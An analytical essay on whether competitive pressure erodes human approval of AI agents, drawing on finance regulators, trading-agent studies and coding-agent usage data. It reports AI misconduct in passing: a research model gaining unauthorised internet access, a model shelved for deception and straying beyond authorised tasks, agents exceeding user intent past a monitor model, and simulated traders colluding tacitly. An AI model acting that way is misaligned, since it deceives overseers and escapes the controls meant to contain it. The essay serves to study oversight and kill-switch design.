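On 30 June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a conference of central bankers in Portugal that it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes. In the speech, *Agents of change* (2026), she also said that existing rules were not designed for autonomous agents, and that regulators might need more sophisticated ways to govern them and hold firms accountable.

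The speech was a change of tone. The Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient, Seers (2026) reported for Reuters. In April, Breeden had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), writing that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, though the risks could grow quickly.

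Breeden's speech describes a financial system that is likely to run with more autonomy, at greater scale and speed, which would make it impractical for a person to approve every action, even at a firm with no competitors. Breeden did not say that competition would remove the human check. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect approval of every action to fail, so the speech supports the part of the claim that its critics already accept.

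The FCA's chief executive came closer to describing competitive pressure. In a June speech quoted in Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, he welcomed the way AI helps new firms challenge established ones and expected some firms to "fall behind the pace". He also called for "the right human oversight", but did not explain how a firm that was falling behind would maintain it.

By November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had concluded that agents still played a limited role in functions on which the financial system depends, and that safeguards should grow as firms give agents more authority. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups.

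Breeden also said the Bank could use simulations to study whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or a kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Existing circuit breakers respond to prices. A switch that stopped only the agents built on a faulty model would work only if exchanges knew which orders came from that model. It could also remove many buyers at once, as the trading firms' own pauses did in the flash crash. Stopping all trading would avoid that problem, but it would also stop traders who weren't using the faulty model.

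### When agents make the same decision

Breeden's main concern about trading was that agents might respond to the same event in the same way and amplify a fall. Suppose 100 funds each hold 1,000 shares in a company, and each has a 10% chance of selling after a piece of bad news. If they decide independently, about ten sell, and more than twenty almost never do. If they all use the same model and read the same news, usually nobody sells, but one time in ten they all sell their shares at once, 100,000 in total.

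Each fund sells equally often in both cases. A person who approves orders at one fund sees a sale of 1,000 shares with a sensible reason attached, and can't tell that 99 other people are looking at the same thing. Approval helps only if the approvers' decisions vary more than the models' decisions do.

Markets had this problem before language models. Khandani and Lo, in a study summarised by Aldridge and Krawciw, showed that forced sales by one or more large computer-driven funds in August 2007 caused losses at many others whose only connection with them was similar holdings. Shared AI suppliers could make such similarity more common. In the UK survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. 凤凰网 reports that only 24% of firms said they understood suppliers' systems in depth, and that 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

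There is some direct evidence that language models make similar mistakes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites an experiment in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. The usual formula for this is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

where n is the number of forecasters, ρ is the correlation between their errors, and n_eff is the number of independent forecasters that would do as well. Ten forecasters are worth 1.4 when ρ is about 0.68. With that correlation, a hundred would still be worth less than 1.5. The same arithmetic would limit what companies gain by having agents check other agents' work, if the checkers share the errors of the agents they check.

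The Bank of England is studying the question with the BIS and Germany's central bank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will put portfolio managers built on language models into a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to learn how the agents interpret information and what makes their decisions more or less alike. They also plan to test ways of changing the agents' behaviour under stress. The project was still under way in late November and had not published results.

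Agents might also coordinate without anyone intending it. Dou and colleagues (2025), whose work Aldridge and Krawciw describe, simulated traders that learn by trial and error. The simulated traders earned more than they should have under competition, without agreeing or communicating, and prices became less informative. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, named collusion among the dangers of AI trading agents in November. A person approving individual trades would have trouble detecting such coordination, because each trade could look normal on its own.

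### Fifteen designs for trading agents

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* is the most thorough study of the checks inside such agents. Its two authors examined 15 academic designs, many of which divide the work among several agents with roles such as analyst, manager and trader. They rated how well each design could foresee a crash, react to it, limit losses and recover. They also rated its protection against false news, attacks on the agent itself, and an attacker's use of the agent to harm others.

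Twelve of the 15 designs got no credit for at least one of the four abilities in a crash. None described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model to finish reasoning, so the emergency stop would depend on the component most likely to be at fault. None required an agent to both identify a news item's source and confirm the item elsewhere before acting on it.

Seven of the designs came with published code, none of which enforced a limit on losses or positions outside the language model. But the code could not send orders to a market either, so a firm using one of these designs would have to build that connection and could add limits at the same time. The ratings also involve a good deal of judgement. When a language model rated the designs separately, 53% of its ratings differed from the researchers'.

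To find out what harm the lack of controls might cause, the researchers gave each of three current models a position in a share and showed it a fake headline. All three sold the whole position. They did the same when shown the fake press release that cut the market value of Emulex, a technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000.

The researchers then put agents that made the same decisions into a simulated market. With 400 agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. In another test, with no fake news, agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2%, about the size of the 2010 crash, to 17.3%.

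The pause that US exchanges apply to large shares did not start in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline. Under the real rule, a fall that is too small or too brief does not trigger it. Two controls that work without a person, an automatic halt inside the agent and fixed loss limits outside the model, removed both the headline crash and the extra fall. The size of the effects depends on the ratio of agents to other traders in the simulation, so the figures are not a forecast for a real market.

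Competition between trading firms can't explain why academic prototypes lack these controls. Researchers tend to judge a trading design by its returns on past data, and a halt that seldom triggers adds little to those returns. Competition would explain the same omission in firms' own systems only if the firms copied the designs, noticed that the controls were missing and left them out to keep up with rivals.

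### How often people let coding agents act alone

Programmers gave agents more freedom earlier than banks did. Auto-GPT, an open-source agent that became popular in spring 2023, required its user to approve each action by default. Users could approve several steps in advance or switch approval off, though the instructions advised against switching it off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for about 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%.

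Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with about 5% for new users. Many of them seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is still a human check, as long as the person notices a problem in time. Part of the difference arises because someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt. The comparison also doesn't prove that experience changes how people supervise, since those who like to delegate may just use the agent more.

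In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of the agent's requests. This helps explain why people tire of answering, though it doesn't prove they were careless, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. Anthropic responded by letting a second AI model decide which actions could go ahead. The second model missed 17% of a small test set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

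### Convenience, trust and fatigue

A programmer who switches off approval usually has no competitor in mind. Even a hobbyist with no rivals would weigh the cost of checking requests against the cost of the mistakes it prevents. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and that reading a request properly takes ten seconds. Catching one harmful action then takes nearly three hours, which costs about $280 if the programmer's time is worth $100 an hour. That is well worth paying to prevent the loss of a customer database, but not to prevent a mistake that costs $50 to repair.

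The sum holds only if the person reads the thousandth request as carefully as the first. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic, because oversight wears down the overseer. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails.

A person who approves an agent's actions has to understand the task, follow a plan with many steps, and foresee what each action might cause. The agent produces its reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The approval step at Citigroup failed in a similar way when the trader clicked past 711 warnings.

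This is a position paper that relies heavily on studies of older kinds of automation. The evidence on agents is newer and includes many users' reports of their own experience. But if the paper's argument is right, a company can keep its human check while competitors drop theirs and still lose most of the protection the check provides.

Competition could weaken human approval in two ways. An employer may expect more work from staff who have agents, which leaves them less time to read requests. Companies that sell agents also compete for users who dislike interruptions. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers mostly measure success by speed, accuracy and output, and treat oversight as a separate matter. They recommend deliberate pauses at important moments, rotating the people who approve actions, and practice to maintain their skills. All of these take working time, so a firm under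 pressure from rivals has a reason to skip them.

Anthropic's figures can't separate these causes. A better test would compare companies in crowded markets with public bodies or hobbyists who use the same agent for similar tasks. If all of them switched off approval at the same rate, convenience and trust would explain it better than competition.

### OpenAI pauses training and shelves a model

The clearest evidence against the claim comes from OpenAI. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to Axios, it had already announced a two-week pause of some training in August.

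OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model also has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. In these checks, people decide whether a whole model may continue rather than approving single actions.

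OpenAI accepted several delays for safety within three months, and the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed was OpenAI's own. This contradicts the simplest version of the claim, that no company in a race will accept such a delay. The September pause followed an incident that had exposed a weakness, much as Citigroup tightened its limits within days of its trading error.

But the delays were short. The longest pause lasted about two weeks, and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Nobody outside the company knows how much business it lost, or whether it would have held back for a year while rivals released better models. OpenAI has a reason to describe its caution favourably, and it may have hoped to avoid stricter regulation. The new requirements are only a few months old, so it's too early to say whether they will last once memories of the incident fade.

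### Markets and AI agents compared

Electronic markets resemble AI agents in some of the ways that affect human checks and differ in others.

| Feature | Electronic markets | AI agents | Human checks on agents are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for speed | Microseconds can decide who trades | Total output usually matters more than arriving first | Easier to keep |
| Reversing errors | Exchanges cancel some trades, but most losses are final | Most coding errors are reversible, but leaks and many payments are not | Easier to keep for a few important actions |
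| Visible losses | Usually the same day | Quickly in coding, slowly in law or advice | Harder to keep |
| Power to stop everyone | Common halts in US shares | Mostly within one organisation | Harder to enforce |
| A simple automated substitute | Limits on price, size and credit | Available for only some actions | Harder to replace |

In a race between trading firms, a short check can lose a firm as much money as a long one. For most work that agents do, longer checks cost more, so a company can save money by checking less without giving up checks altogether. The pressure to check less comes from the number of requests. If one person runs ten agents and each asks for approval every three minutes, that person gets 200 requests an hour, or one every 18 seconds. A rival whose staff approve only important actions can run many more agents with the same number of people.

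Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, but they can't take back a sent email or a leaked password. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. If that share applied to the person with ten agents, approving only irreversible actions would mean fewer than two requests an hour, slow enough for people to pay attention. However, software would have to recognise those actions in advance, and a series of harmless-looking steps can also add up to serious damage, as millions of normal-sized orders did at Knight.

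Knight and Citigroup knew within the hour that something had gone badly wrong. Reid and colleagues point out that software errors also show up quickly, because a program can test the result, whereas in law a qualified person has to judge it. A law firm whose agent overlooks a clause in a contract may not find out for years. Until then, the firm would have little reason to restore a check it had dropped, and its reviewers would get no reminder that the agent makes mistakes. Coding is therefore a poor guide to other professions. Programmers may be right to require approval for fewer actions because their errors show up soon, but lawyers who copied them would be taking a larger risk.

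Stopping all AI agents is harder than halting all trading in US shares. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organisation controls, agents from several organisations that share a set of rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. OpenAI can halt its training jobs, and a marketplace can suspend agents that break its rules, but no one can stop all agents on the open internet. A supplier can cut off customers who use its model, but it can't switch off copies that people have downloaded and run themselves.

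The payment system may offer a partial substitute. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, suggests that withdrawing agents' access to networks such as Visa and SWIFT could work as a kill switch, since an agent without money can do little on a large scale. Withdrawing access would not stop an agent that does damage without paying for anything. Payment companies also compete, so if only one of them blocked agents, it might lose customers to the others, as an exchange might if it alone halted trading.

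Brokers that replaced people with automated tests kept a reliable defence against the largest errors. Agents that trade or make payments can have the same protection through limits on spending, losses and permitted recipients. But deciding whether an agent should send a particular email to a client or delete a particular file takes judgement, which fixed limits cannot replace. The available substitute for a person is another AI model, which may miss one bad action in six and may overlook the same kinds of problem as the first model.
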